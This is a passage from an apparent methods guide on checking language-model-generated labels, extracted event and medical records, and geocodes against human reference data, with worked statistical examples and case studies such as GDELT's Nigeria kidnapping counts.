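Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known answers by hiding most of the reference labels, then counted how many labels each approach needed to detect an effect. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 449 human-labeled images without a computer's predictions and 189 with them. Across six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. In every case, the interval based on predictions alone missed the true value.

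In one of the six problems, the researchers had 1,596 reference labels for plots of land in the Amazon, collected largely through field visits, and predictions of forest cover from satellite images. To show that some forest had disappeared between 2000 and 2015, they needed 35 reference labels when they used the labels alone and 21 when they combined them with the predictions.

The two-regression correction would also suit studies that use a map as data. An economist studying whether forest loss declines with distance from a road could regress the mapped loss on distance, regress the map's errors on distance for a random sample of plots, and subtract the second slope from the first. The correction matters if, for example, the map misses a larger share of small clearings far from roads than near them.

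### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), for regressions in which the label is the outcome. It requires that every document has a known chance of expert labelling, above zero, but these chances can differ between documents. It works as follows:

1. Divide the documents at random into groups, for example five.
2. For each group, train a small statistical model on the expert-labelled documents in the other groups. It predicts the expert label from the generated label, the explanatory variables and any other useful information.
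3. Calculate a corrected outcome for every document. For an unchecked document, this is the prediction. For a checked one, it is prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of being checked.
4. Run the regression on the corrected outcomes.

Training on the other groups ensures that no document's own expert label affects its prediction.

Suppose experts check 1% of the reports that the language model did not label as protests, and the small model predicts a 4% chance that each of these is a protest. Unchecked reports get a corrected outcome of 0.04. A checked report gets 0.04 + 0.96 / 0.01, or 96.04, if it describes a protest, and −3.96 if it doesn't. The average over all the reports is right because each checked report also represents 99 unchecked ones, but the corrected outcomes are useless as labels for single reports.

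The average is still right if the prediction is poor. Suppose the small model predicts 20% when the true share is 4%. The unchecked reports then get 0.20, but the checked reports average −15.8. Since the checked reports make up 1% of the total, the overall average is 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.01 × 15.8, or 0.04. However, a poor prediction makes the corrected outcomes vary more, which widens the interval.

Egami and colleagues tested this on datasets where a language model's accuracy ranged from 36% to 78%, using 100 expert labels each time. These are three of the results, with error given as the typical distance, in percentage points, between the estimated and true share of a class.

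| Task | Model accuracy | Error, generated labels alone | Error, expert labels alone | Error, DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Power | 61% | 26.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For misinformation, DSL made 100 expert labels about as useful as 135. On the other tasks, where the generated labels were less accurate, it gained almost nothing but didn't make the estimates worse. Its 95% intervals contained the true share about 94 to 96% of the time in all three tasks. Intervals from the generated labels alone contained the true share less than 1% of the time for misinformation, even though the model was most accurate on that task.

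Egami and colleagues also tried using the small model's predictions directly, without the correction in step 3. The typical error was similar to DSL's, but the intervals were less reliable. They suggest this may be the better choice for someone who mainly wants a close estimate and doesn't need a guaranteed interval.

The confidence-driven method in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* uses this kind of correction and makes some documents more likely to be checked than others. The language model labels each document and outputs a probability that the label is correct. A second model, trained on the human labels collected so far, estimates how large the errors are at each level of confidence. Documents with larger expected errors are more likely to be selected for checking and count for correspondingly less in the estimate. An adjustable weight, like w above,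 limits the influence of poor generated labels, so in large samples the estimate is no worse than one based on the same human labels alone.

### Prediction and estimation

Researchers also use language models to predict outcomes, such as whether a share price will rise after a news report. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) distinguishes this from estimation, in which the generated labels measure something in the text for a later analysis. The two uses require different safeguards.

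For prediction, the condition is "no training leakage", meaning that the test texts must not overlap with the model's training data in a way that affects its measured performance. Otherwise, a model may seem to forecast an event whose outcome was described in its training data.

To test for leakage, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and asked for the rest. It completed 344 descriptions word for word, which suggests that it had memorised them. When told to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still completed 330 exactly. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

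GPT-4o also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this accuracy partly to leakage, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time. The exact completions are much stronger evidence of leakage.

The safest way to avoid leakage is to use a model with fixed, published weights and test it on documents that appeared after its release. Confidential documents can also work if they were never public. A random sample from a known collection is enough if the claim covers only that collection, because the sampled documents are as likely to be in the model's training data as the others. Such a sample doesn't show how well the model would predict new events.

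Leakage is less of a problem for estimation, because a random validation sample reflects whatever the model has memorised about the rest of the collection. A public test set may not, because the model may have seen the correct labels for those items only.

The main threat to estimation is labelling error. Ludwig and colleagues show that when the label is the outcome, the bias in a regression equals the coefficient from regressing the labelling errors on the explanatory variables. They recommend the two-regression correction. Econometricians have used validation samples to deal with such errors for decades.

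They tested the correction on the bills, which trained annotators had already labeled by policy topic. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. They repeated this with different topics, explanatory variables and prompts, and with four models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The uncorrected results were often substantially biased, while the corrected ones were reliably unbiased. In every combination, the corrected results were also closer on average to the right answer than results from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 human labels.

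The correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by choosing a prompt. Without it, changing the prompt or model in a study of financial headlines could reverse the apparent relationship between good news and share prices. Whichever prompt is used, the corrected result is an estimate of what the researcher would find by labelling everything by hand. These estimates still differ by chance, so a researcher who tries 20 prompts and reports the most favourable corrected result can mislead readers.

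Ludwig and colleagues consider alternatives to a validation sample and reject each one. Assuming that the model makes no errors is hard to defend. Treating different prompts as independent measurements doesn't work, because their errors are related. Defining the concept as whatever a particular model outputs would make the labels correct by definition. But if 60% of models and prompts then showed a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, it would be unclear what anyone had learned about the world.

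Camuffo and colleagues combine answers from several prompts and runs, and see this as complementing this correction. Combining answers can make the labels more stable, and the validation sample then removes the remaining bias.

### Twenty-one strategies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested how well human labels protect against wrong conclusions, using the hypotheses from their study of labelling errors. They compared three ways of choosing items for people to label: at random, by the model's lowest confidence, and by predicted error. They also compared three ways of using the human labels:

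- analyse only the human labels
- replace the model's labels with human ones where available, and keep the model's labels for everything else
- apply a statistical correction, either DSL or the confidence-driven method

Where the analysis used model labels, they also varied how they chose the model, which made 21 strategies in total.

Mixing human and model labels without correction gave false positives for 30 to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference. With 100 human labels and no model, the rate was about 10%. The confidence-driven correction lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it considerably. But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did.

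To see why, suppose that in the language example protests make up 12% of the English reports and 14% of the Indonesian ones. With 500 checks per language, the corrected analysis would detect this difference only about 30% of the time, and an analysis of the human labels alone would detect it about 15% of the time. The uncorrected labels would almost always show a significant difference in the wrong direction, because the model misses so many Indonesian protests.

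Baumann and colleagues call this an inherent statistical trade-off, not a failure of the methods. The uncorrected analysis treats thousands of generated labels as if they were all correct, so its intervals are too narrow. It detects more real differences partly because it produces more positive findings overall, both true and false. If a validation sample is too small to distinguish a two-point difference from zero, the interval should be wide enough to include both. To narrow it, a researcher has to check more items or use a more accurate model.

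That defence doesn't explain another of their findings. With 1,000 human labels, analysing those labels alone gave fewer false positives than the corrections did at any given rate of missed and reversed effects. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20% with the human labels alone, compared with 31 to 50% with the models' labels and no safeguard. This seems to conflict with the results of Ludwig and colleagues, where the correction always improved on human labels alone.

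The tasks may explain part of the difference. Ludwig and colleagues labelled the policy topics of bills, while Baumann's tasks included political ideology and framing, on which the models did much worse. Baumann and colleagues also split tasks with many classes into separate yes-or-no tasks, which creates rare classes. As the protest example shows, a correction helps little when errors are common compared with the class. Baumann's datasets were also fairly small, with at most about 10,000 texts and often fewer than 2,000. When people have labelled 1,000 of 1,600 texts, the model's labels for the other 600 can't add much.

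Some combinations also broke the corrections' assumptions. In one, DSL was applied after people had labelled only the items with the lowest confidence, so the other items had no chance of being selected. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply to large samples, and 100 labels may be too few to train DSL's small model or choose a good weight.

The comparison supports using human labels alone when they cover much of the collection or the model is poor at the task. Baumann and colleagues also found that when very few human labels are available, adding labels from a strong model can reduce the overall risk. Halterman and Keith recommend the combined approach because it takes little of the researcher's time. In their protest example, the researcher spends two weeks on the codebook and one day labelling a random sample. A team can calculate both estimates from the same validation sample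 and compare their margins, if it decides in advance how to choose between them.

### Errors that correction leaves in place

All these methods move the result towards what the coders would have found if they had labelled everything, so they don't correct mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose the coders in the first example had overlooked the same 36 protests as the model and noticed only its 15 false alarms. The correction would then lower the estimate from 10% to 8.5%, further from the true 12.1%. The margin would also shrink to about 0.8 points, because the model would appear to make fewer errors.

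The correction also depends on how the team chose the sample. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the reference labels across classes, which doesn't produce a simple random sample. Suppose the model labelled 10% of a collection of reports "protest", and the team checks 500 of those and 500 of the rest. The reference label minus the generated label averages −0.15 in the first group and +0.04 in the second. Weighting the two groups equally gives a correction of −0.055 and an estimated share of 4.5%, which is wrong. Weighting them by their shares of the collection, 10% and 90%, gives a correction of +0.021 and the right answer, 12.1%. If the team picked the items by hand or didn't record how it chose them, it can't work out the weights.

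Halterman and Keith found in their simulations of peaceful and violent protests that the correction also cannot fix an incomplete codebook. More expert labels would only make the estimate for the wrong concept more precise.

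## Extracted facts and events: what one record stands for

When a model sorts 1,000 news reports into "protest" and "no protest", there are 1,000 labels to check, because the researcher supplied the list of items. When a model extracts floods from the same reports, its output also determines the number of records. The model can invent a flood, miss one, record one flood twice, merge two floods into one record, or give a real flood the wrong date or death toll. Coders therefore have to work out which records should exist before they can check their contents.

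### Counting records and fields

Precision and recall can be calculated for records if coders read the sources and make their own list of events:

- record precision = records that match an event in the sources / all records
- record recall = events in the sources that have a record / all events in the sources
- field accuracy = correct values / values checked in the matched records

Overall accuracy has no equivalent here, because nobody can count the events that the model rightly left out.

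Suppose a set of news articles describes ten disasters, and a model extracts nine records from them. (The figures are invented.)

| Event | Deaths in the articles | Deaths in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Flood A | 12 | 12 |
| Flood B | 7 | 7 |
| Flood C | 15 | 51 |
| Storm A | 40 | 40 |
| Storm B | 5 | 5 |
| Storm C | 6 | no record |
| Landslide A | 3 | 3 |
| Landslide B | 4 | no record |
| Heatwave | 20 | 20 |
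| Wildfire | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency drill | no event | 9 |
| Total | 114 | 149 |

Eight of the nine records match a real event, so record precision is 89%. Eight of the ten events have a record, so recall is 80%. The death toll is right in seven of the eight matched records, or 88%. For Flood C, the model entered the 51 injured as dead. It also recorded a drill with nine imaginary victims as a real flood.

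The dataset has nearly the right number of events, but its death toll is 31% too high. Almost all of the excess comes from Flood C. With the correct figure for that flood, the total would have been 113, close to the true toll, because the nine invented deaths nearly cancel the ten missed ones.

A coder who compares each of the nine records with its article will find the drill and the wrong toll, but not Storm C or Landslide B. To find missed events, coders have to read whole sources, including some from which the model extracted nothing. Suppose a model extracts at least one record from 1,000 of 5,000 articles. Coders read 100 of those and find 120 events, 105 of which have a record. They also read 100 of the other 4,000 articles and find three events, none of which has a record. Scaled up to all 5,000 articles, these counts give 1,050 recorded events out of an estimated 1,320, a recall of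 80%. Without the second group, the estimate would have been 88%. The 80% figure is rough because it depends on the three events found in that group.

This counts an event once for every article that describes it. The model may miss a flood in one article but find it in another, so recall for distinct floods is usually higher. Measuring that recall requires working out which articles describe the same flood.

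The results also depend on how the team matches records to events. Suppose a storm hits two provinces, and the model makes a record for each while the coders list one storm. The second record then counts as invented even though everything in it is true. If the rule requires the exact date, a record that is one day off counts as one invented event and one missed event. If the rule allows a month, two separate floods may be counted as one. The codebook should therefore state what one record stands for and how close the dates and places must be for a match.

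### Faithful to the source, or true

All of these measures test fidelity, or whether the record agrees with its source. The source may still be wrong, so checking whether a death toll is correct requires better evidence from outside the source, such as an official inquiry.

Comparing two databases is a poor substitute for either test. Li and colleagues compared their database of climate disasters, drawn from Wikipedia, with EM-DAT, a widely used disaster database compiled by people. Of the 181 events in both, only 32 had the same death toll. For 86 events, the Wikipedia figure was at least 50% higher or lower than EM-DAT's. These gaps may not be extraction errors, because the two databases use different sources and define events and impacts differently.

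An outside list can still reveal missed events. *Natural hazard database from Internet publications* (Derkacheva, Sakirkina and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to extract floods, storms, fires and other hazards from Russian news. The resulting database included all 17 events that EM-DAT recorded for 2018 to 2024. With so few events, the true recall could be as low as about 82%. Disasters in EM-DAT also tend to be large and widely reported, while the Russian database is meant to include small local ones, which are easier to miss.

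### The kidnappings that were news reports

On 14 April 2014, the armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 schoolgirls from Chibok in north-eastern Nigeria. In the following weeks, the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight published two posts on kidnapping in the country, using the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT). Software compiles this database from news around the world. According to OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, the site reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of 2014, including 151 on the day of the Chibok abduction. A map showed a cluster in Kaduna state, in the middle of the country.

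GDELT's records were media reports, so one abduction could produce many records. The software was meant to remove duplicates but often failed when reports conflicted. For example, early reports of the number of girls missing ranged from just over 100 to 234. An event can therefore have more records if reports about it conflict.

Checking each record against its own article might not have revealed the problem, because each article did report a kidnapping and all 151 records could have been faithful to their articles. The mistake was to count the records as separate kidnappings. Reading 20 of the articles and counting the different abductions they described would probably have revealed this within an hour.

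The apparent rise over the years needed a further check because GDELT processes far more news than it used to. The same number of kidnappings would produce more records in 2014 than in 1990. A researcher could randomly sample records from several years and work out how many records each kidnapping had produced. FiveThirtyEight first tried a quicker remedy, dividing the number of kidnapping records by the total number of GDELT records for the same day. This adjusts for the growth in news, but not for the exceptional attention that one abduction received.

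The Kaduna cluster arose because GDELT placed kidnappings at the centre of Nigeria by default when a report gave no more specific location. Listing the most common coordinates and reading a few of the corresponding articles would have exposed this.

None of these checks would have found kidnappings that no journalist reported. OpenNews points out that outsiders saw little of the violence in northern Nigeria, so GDELT was weakest where people most needed data, and only local sources could have filled that gap.

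FiveThirtyEight's editors added a correction, which Salon reprinted in full, to the post with the map. They acknowledged errors "fundamental to the analysis": treating reports as kidnappings, ignoring the growth in news, and mapping the default location. They also said that the conflicting reports about Chibok probably explained at least some of the recent rise.

### Two disaster databases

Each record in Derkacheva and colleagues' database stands for one news item. To handle repeated reports, a program groups records that are close in time and place into events. Avalanche reports must have the same date and nearly the same location to be grouped, while flood reports can be up to 15 days and many kilometres apart. The program grouped 36,900 records into 20,800 events, most of them forecasts. One 2024 flood in the southern Urals had more than 300 news items, so someone counting records would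 count it more than 300 times.

To test the extraction, one annotator per item filled in the same fields for up to 2,065 news items. A second person compared the first person's answers with the model's and reread the text where the two differed. The model's recall was 97% for the region and 98% for the year. For events that had actually happened, recall was 87% for the start date and 68% for the end date, which is often unclear because articles appear before the event is over.

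Some of the highest scores are misleading, because most news items give no figure for deaths or losses, and leaving the field empty then counts as correct. The researchers therefore also calculated recall only for items where the text or the model gave a figure.

| Field | Recall, all 2,065 items | Recall, items with a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dead | 99.9% | 98.8% (86 items) |
| Number of people affected | 99.0% | 74.7% (80 items) |
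| Monetary loss | 99.8% | 76.0% (30 items) |

Anyone adding up the losses needs the last column. Its figure for money is based on only 30 items, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 88%.

The test also leaves out mistakes made before the text reached the model. A keyword filter had reduced 8.3 million news items to 52,400, or 0.6%. The researchers report that the filter kept 92% of the relevant items in a test on 300 random articles. But if relevant items are anywhere near as rare as 0.6%, 300 random articles from the full collection would include only about two. The test set must have had a much higher share of articles about hazards, so the 92% may not hold for the full collection.

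Li and colleagues tested their Wikipedia database on 156 events, which four researchers had annotated by hand, and used a separate 70 to develop the prompts. They scored numbers by the size of the error:

error = |coders' number − model's number| / (coders' number + model's number)

A toll of 11 instead of 10 gets an error score of 0.05, and 100 instead of 10 gets 0.82. An entry that appears only in the model's data or only in the coders' data gets 1. This scoring suits a database of impacts better than exact matching, which would treat 11 and 100 as equally wrong.

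The average error was about 0.03 for the total deaths in an event, 0.66 for deaths by country, and 0.62 for deaths by region or town. The abstract gives only scores for whole events, although the database contains 2,733 events and more than 50,000 entries for countries and smaller places. The totals are easy to find because 151 of the 156 test articles had an information box, which often states the number of deaths.

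At the lower levels, the model's output differed from the coders' mainly in which entries it included. For deaths, the model produced an average of 1.60 national entries per event, compared with 0.89 from the coders. For injuries, it produced 1.47, compared with 0.22. Many of the model's entries named a place but gave no number, and others put a regional figure at the national level. But some of the extra entries were right. For Typhoon Kate in 1970, the coders recorded only the total of 631 deaths. The model also correctly assigned those deaths to the Philippines and to southern Mindanao, but both entries were counted as errors.

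The team then cleaned the data, for example by removing entries without a number and adding up regional figures where a national one was missing. They did not compare the cleaned database with the coders' annotations, because the entries no longer corresponded. The scores therefore describe the data before cleaning, and the database that people download may be better or worse. Checking a random sample of its records against the articles would show how many are wrong. Finding missed entries would also require reading a sample of whole articles.

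### Medical records

Reading the whole source is especially laborious in medicine. *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records* (Dickerson, McClure and colleagues, 2026) used models to extract the medical histories of 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford, whose median file had about 3,100 pages. Four oncologists extracted the same facts. For drug treatments, a second oncologist repeated the extraction independently to show how closely two experts would agree.

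To compare two lists of drugs, the researchers divided the number of drugs on both lists by the number on either. If two lists of ten have nine drugs in common, the result is 9 / 11, or 0.82. The two oncologists averaged 0.95, and the best model scored 0.91 against the first oncologist. The gap was larger for lines of therapy, which are courses of one or more drugs that doctors give as a single plan. The second oncologist scored 0.86 and the best model 0.77. In this harder task, readers can also disagree about where one record ends and the next begins. If a patient stops one of two drugs because of side effects, one reader may record a new line while another continues the old one.

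Research coordinators, who often do this work, scored 0.70 for drugs and 0.53 for lines, so their work would have been a poor reference.

How much error to allow in extracted dates should depend on the planned analysis. An error of one month hardly matters in a study of survival over ten years, but it can make a complication appear to come before the drug that caused it. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), between 40% and 95% of extracted dates exactly matched the experts' dates, depending on the type of information. Allowing a difference of one month raised some of these figures by up to 45 percentage points.

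*Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes VALID, a three-part framework for cancer data. First, experts extract each variable for a sample of patients, and researchers compare the results with the model's. Second, automated checks look for contradictions and implausible values. Third, researchers run the same analysis on the model's data and on data that people extracted, or compare the result with an outside standard. The framework also calls for separate results for each demographic group.

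The automated checks can cover every patient, while experts can only read a sample. For example, a program can flag a treatment that starts before the diagnosis. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* notes that a date only days off can put events out of order, even when the variable looks accurate enough by itself. But checking the order of events won't catch a wrong date that leaves the order unchanged.

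In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, Ward, Qian and colleagues at Flatiron, which owns the data, applied VALID to a dataset of 373,524 patients. For each variable, two people extracted the facts for 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 was about 2% below theirs for the diagnosis and its date, and 0.5% below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. For one group of treated patients, median survival was 25.3 months with the model's data and 24.4 months with data extracted by people.

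Similar survival figures are reassuring for that analysis, but they are weak evidence that individual records are correct, because errors can cancel. Dickerson and colleagues found a median survival of 78.2 months with the oncologists' data and with data from each of the two best models. Fewer than half of the patients had a recorded date of death, and this analysis treated the others as having died at their last follow-up. Their end dates therefore didn't depend on anyone extracting a date of death correctly, which is another reason the figures could match.

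In a less reassuring comparison, the oncologists' data showed that patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors had 1.86 times the risk of death of other patients, a statistically significant difference. With the two models' data, the ratios were 1.66 and 1.60, and neither was statistically significant. The estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, but a researcher with only the models' data would have reported no significant increase in risk.

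Newer projects differ in whether the reviewers see the model's answers. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors compared the extracted facts with the source text side by side. The team set its method in advance and calculated that it needed at least 171 cases per section of the summaries. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 99.8%, though doctors who see an answer may be inclined to accept it. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for a prostate cancer study, instead has two annotators independently read the files of at least 200 randomly selected patients. It also links every extracted value to its source document so that later users can check it.

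### Evidence synthesis and ecology

A systematic review gathers the results of all the studies on a question. There are often only a few dozen, so people can check every extracted value instead of a sample. Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently because one wrong number can change a pooled result.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do the first extraction. In six ongoing reviews, versions of Anthropic's Claude extracted data from 63 studies and a person verified the extracted data, while other people did all the work without a model. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced each answer then judged the 9,341 data items.

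| | Model, then human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Model-assisted extraction was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These figures include the human check, so they don't show how accurate the model was alone. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. The finished tables had nearly perfect precision, so checking precision alone would not have revealed the missed items.

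Precision may also look high because of how a team classifies wrong values. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for a similar test on 100 trials in children, counts a wrongly extracted value as a false negative. If precision is calculated from true and false positives, wrong values don't lower it. Separate counts of missing, invented and wrong values are clearer.

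The plan also counts only the first mistake when one leads to others. For example, someone who picks the wrong primary outcome for a trial will also get the time point and result for that outcome wrong. Of the 70 items per trial, 26 depend on another item in this way. Counting only the first mistake is a fair measure of how often the extractor errs, but understates how much of the table is wrong. And since the adjudicator will look only at items on which the two methods disagree, an item will count as correct if both make the same mistake.

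Reviewers also have shared guidance from RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), an international initiative that Cochrane helps to lead. In slides on RAISE, Flemyng, one of Cochrane's editorial heads, lists questions to ask about a tool, including where its test data came from and whether it performs well enough for the task. The performance needed depends on how much harm an error could do and how closely people supervise the tool. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a software vendor's summary, adds that people should check for invented and missing data, and test a tool again before using it in a new field.

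The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which promotes systematic reviews on environmental questions, joined Cochrane in a statement supporting the RAISE recommendations. But extraction accuracy measured on reports of medical trials may not carry over to ecological papers. A trial usually has a few groups of patients and one primary outcome, while a field study may report 20 species at five sites over three years. Depending on the question, that study could be one record, 20 (one per species), 100 (one per species at each site) or 300 (one per species at each site in each year).

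Museum specimens pose a similar problem to GDELT. Botanists often divide a collected plant among several herbaria, and each catalogues its own piece. Even if a model extracts the data from every label correctly, the table will show several finds where there was one. To count finds, a researcher has to group the records by collector, date and collecting number, then check a sample of the groups for specimens that were wrongly combined or wrongly kept separate.

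## Geocodes: errors of distance, of place and of level

Once a museum has grouped its duplicate specimens, it still has to map where each one was found. A geocode is the location that a person or program assigns to a place description, as coordinates or as a boundary. A language model can give coordinates from what it learned in training, or it can pick out the place names in the text and a gazetteer (a database that links place names to coordinates or boundaries) can supply the location.

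The simplest error is one of distance, where the point is near the right place but not on it. A program can also choose another place with the same or a similar name. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) describes an older program that placed "St. Paul's Parish", a church district in central Virginia, in the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away.

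An error of level puts an event in a unit that is too large or too small. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a language model that searches the GeoNames gazetteer step by step. The agent placed "eastern South Sudan" in the state of Eastern Equatoria, although the reviewers had chosen the whole country. The paper compares the agent with an older program, which placed the "central Mediterranean" in the Philippine city of Davao, possibly because GeoNames lists "central" as another name for the city.

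Some programs return the centre of a county or country when they can't find a place. This caused GDELT to show a false cluster of kidnappings in the middle of Nigeria. Other programs return no answer, which does less harm because users can see that the location is missing, while a default centre looks like any other coordinate in the table.

Models that work from memory can also get a single character wrong. *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) found that models sometimes dropped the minus sign from a longitude. A point near Houston, at 95 degrees west, would then be placed in Tibet, at 95 degrees east.

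### Why the mean distance misleads

Fernando and colleagues gave several models 500 descriptions of places in New Zealand where people had collected specimens. Half of GPT-4o's answers were within about 9 km of the recorded location, but its mean error was 476 km. A few very large errors can raise the mean this much. If the model placed 12 of the 500 specimens in England, about 19,000 km away, those errors alone would add more than 450 km to the mean.

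| Model and prompt | Median error | Mean error | Within 10 km | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, description only | 9.1 km | 476 km | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, region named | 8.7 km | 45 km | 55% | 8% |
| GPT-5, told to think step by step | 7.2 km | 159 km | 59% | 10% |
| GPT-5, region named | 7.8 km | 51 km | 57% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on New Zealand records, region named | 3.8 km | 52 km | 71% | 31% |

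Naming the region in the prompt cut GPT-4o's mean error by nine-tenths but hardly changed the median, because it mostly prevented the enormous errors. It is an easy precaution. The table also shows that ranking models by mean error can be misleading. GPT-4o with the region named has the lowest mean error of the five, but the much smaller Mistral model placed far more specimens within 10 km.

The mean and median error both leave out places for which a program gives no answer. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) compared methods on 365 place names that it treated as missing from gazetteers. Two methods had almost the same mean error, 9.2 and 9.0 km, but the first gave no answer for 108 names, while the second answered all of them. Of all 365 names, the first placed 20% within 1 km and the second 36%.

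A team should therefore report four figures:

- the median error
- the share of all places located within a distance that matters to the study
- coverage, which is the share of places that received an answer
- the share of all places assigned to the right administrative unit, such as a district

Many tests of geocoders count an answer as correct if it is within 161 km (100 miles) of the true location. A circle with that radius has nearly the same area as Austria, so a geocoder can score high and still place many events in the wrong district.

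Even an error of 10 km can be too large if the districts are small. Suppose the districts are squares, events are equally likely anywhere in them, and every point is 10 km off in a random direction. About 12% of events will then land in a neighbouring district if districts are 100 km across, 24% if they are 50 km across, and 56% if they are 20 km across. Real districts have irregular shapes and the errors vary in size, so it is better to measure the share of events placed in the right district directly.

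### Tests of models as geocoders

In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers typically varied by less than 20 m in each direction, but their average was 316 m too far north. GPT-4o's answers varied by about 150 m from north to south, and their average was about 220 m from the column. Gemini was more consistent but less accurate, with a typical error of 317 m compared with 268 m for GPT-4o.

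They also gave the models a grid of 840 points across Austria and asked which federal state each point was in. GPT-4o was right about 81% of them and Gemini about 86%. GPT-4o recognised fewer than half of the points in the state of Salzburg. Researchers have no reason to use a language model here, because mapping software can work out the state from the coordinates and a file of boundaries.

Masis and O'Connor tested models' memory of places separately from their ability to reason about them. They used 1,000 Wikipedia descriptions that locate a place in relation to others, as in "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". In the memory test, a model received a place's name and country and had to give its coordinates. In the reasoning test, it received a description without the place's name, and the coordinates of the other places mentioned.

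All three models did much better on the second test, although it sounds harder. Their mean errors were 215 to 326 km when they worked from memory and 36 to 92 km when they were given the coordinates. Since these are means, a few lost minus signs could explain part of the gap. But the rectangles the models drew around each place also matched the true ones better with the coordinates.

The rectangles were still poor. The models often drew a box around the outermost coordinates of the neighbouring places, which included the right area and a lot of surrounding land. The average distance between the predicted and correct centres would not reveal this error, so Masis and O'Connor measured precision (the share of the predicted area that was correct) and recall (the share of the correct area that the prediction covered).

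They then compared two complete systems. In each, one program looked up the places mentioned and a small trained model worked out the answer. With coordinates from Google Maps, the system answered 91% of the cases with a mean error of 241 km. With coordinates that another language model had recalled, it answered 96%, but the mean error rose to 628 km.

A modern gazetteer can also make geocodes worse if the place names are old. Mioduski tested models on land grants from colonial Virginia, which typically describe a plot by landmarks such as a swamp, a path and a neighbour's boundary. He drew 125 grants at random from the test portion of a published volume, and 43 of them matched plots that a local history project had already mapped.

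| Method | Median error | Mean error | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, five answers combined | 12.2 km | 19.2 km | 35% |
| o3, one answer | 14.3 km | 23.4 km | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.4 km | 28.5 km | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Google's geocoder | 34.2 km | 37.2 km | 16% |
| Script written by a hired analyst | 60.2 km | 71.4 km | 5% |
| Centre of the county | 70.5 km | 80.3 km | 5% |

GPT-4.1 did worse with the geocoder than without it. When the first search returned the wrong place, the model sometimes averaged that location with others to produce its answer. With o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the geocoder lowered the mean error from 41.6 to 37.6 km but raised the median from 27.4 to 33.6 km.

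The comparison with the analyst is weak evidence that models beat people. The analyst was one freelancer who spent six hours on a script for all 43 grants, while tracing a single grant properly can take several hours. The sample is also small. The 35% in the top row is 15 of the 43 grants, with a 95% interval of 22% to 50%. The sample came only from the area that the history project had mapped, so the result applies only to central Virginia.

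The reference locations have errors too. In a check of 100 mapped plots, about one in ten was off by 5.9 km or more, so the test can't show which method is accurate to within 1 km. The specimen records have the same problem. Fernando and colleagues cite an estimate that only 83% of the records in their source database have accurate coordinates.

A model might also have seen the history project's map in training. Mioduski hid the landowners' names to test whether o3 had memorised who owned which plot. The mean error rose only from 19.2 to 20.6 km, so o3 probably relied mainly on the landmarks, although it could have memorised those too.

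A good result in one region may not carry over to another. When Fernando and colleagues trained Mistral only on Australian records, it placed 2% of the New Zealand specimens within 10 km, compared with 70% when they trained it on New Zealand records. The model had learned local places during training, as well as how to read a description.

Recent work still finds a use for gazetteers, although newer models may remember more coordinates. In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) tested five text encoders, models that turn text into numbers, on matching place names in articles to about 51,000 gazetteer entries. Comparing each name with every entry often produced huge errors. Searching down the gazetteer's hierarchy, from larger regions to smaller ones, more often gave an answer in the right part of the world but did little to improve exact locations.

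### Three geocoded versions of one disaster database

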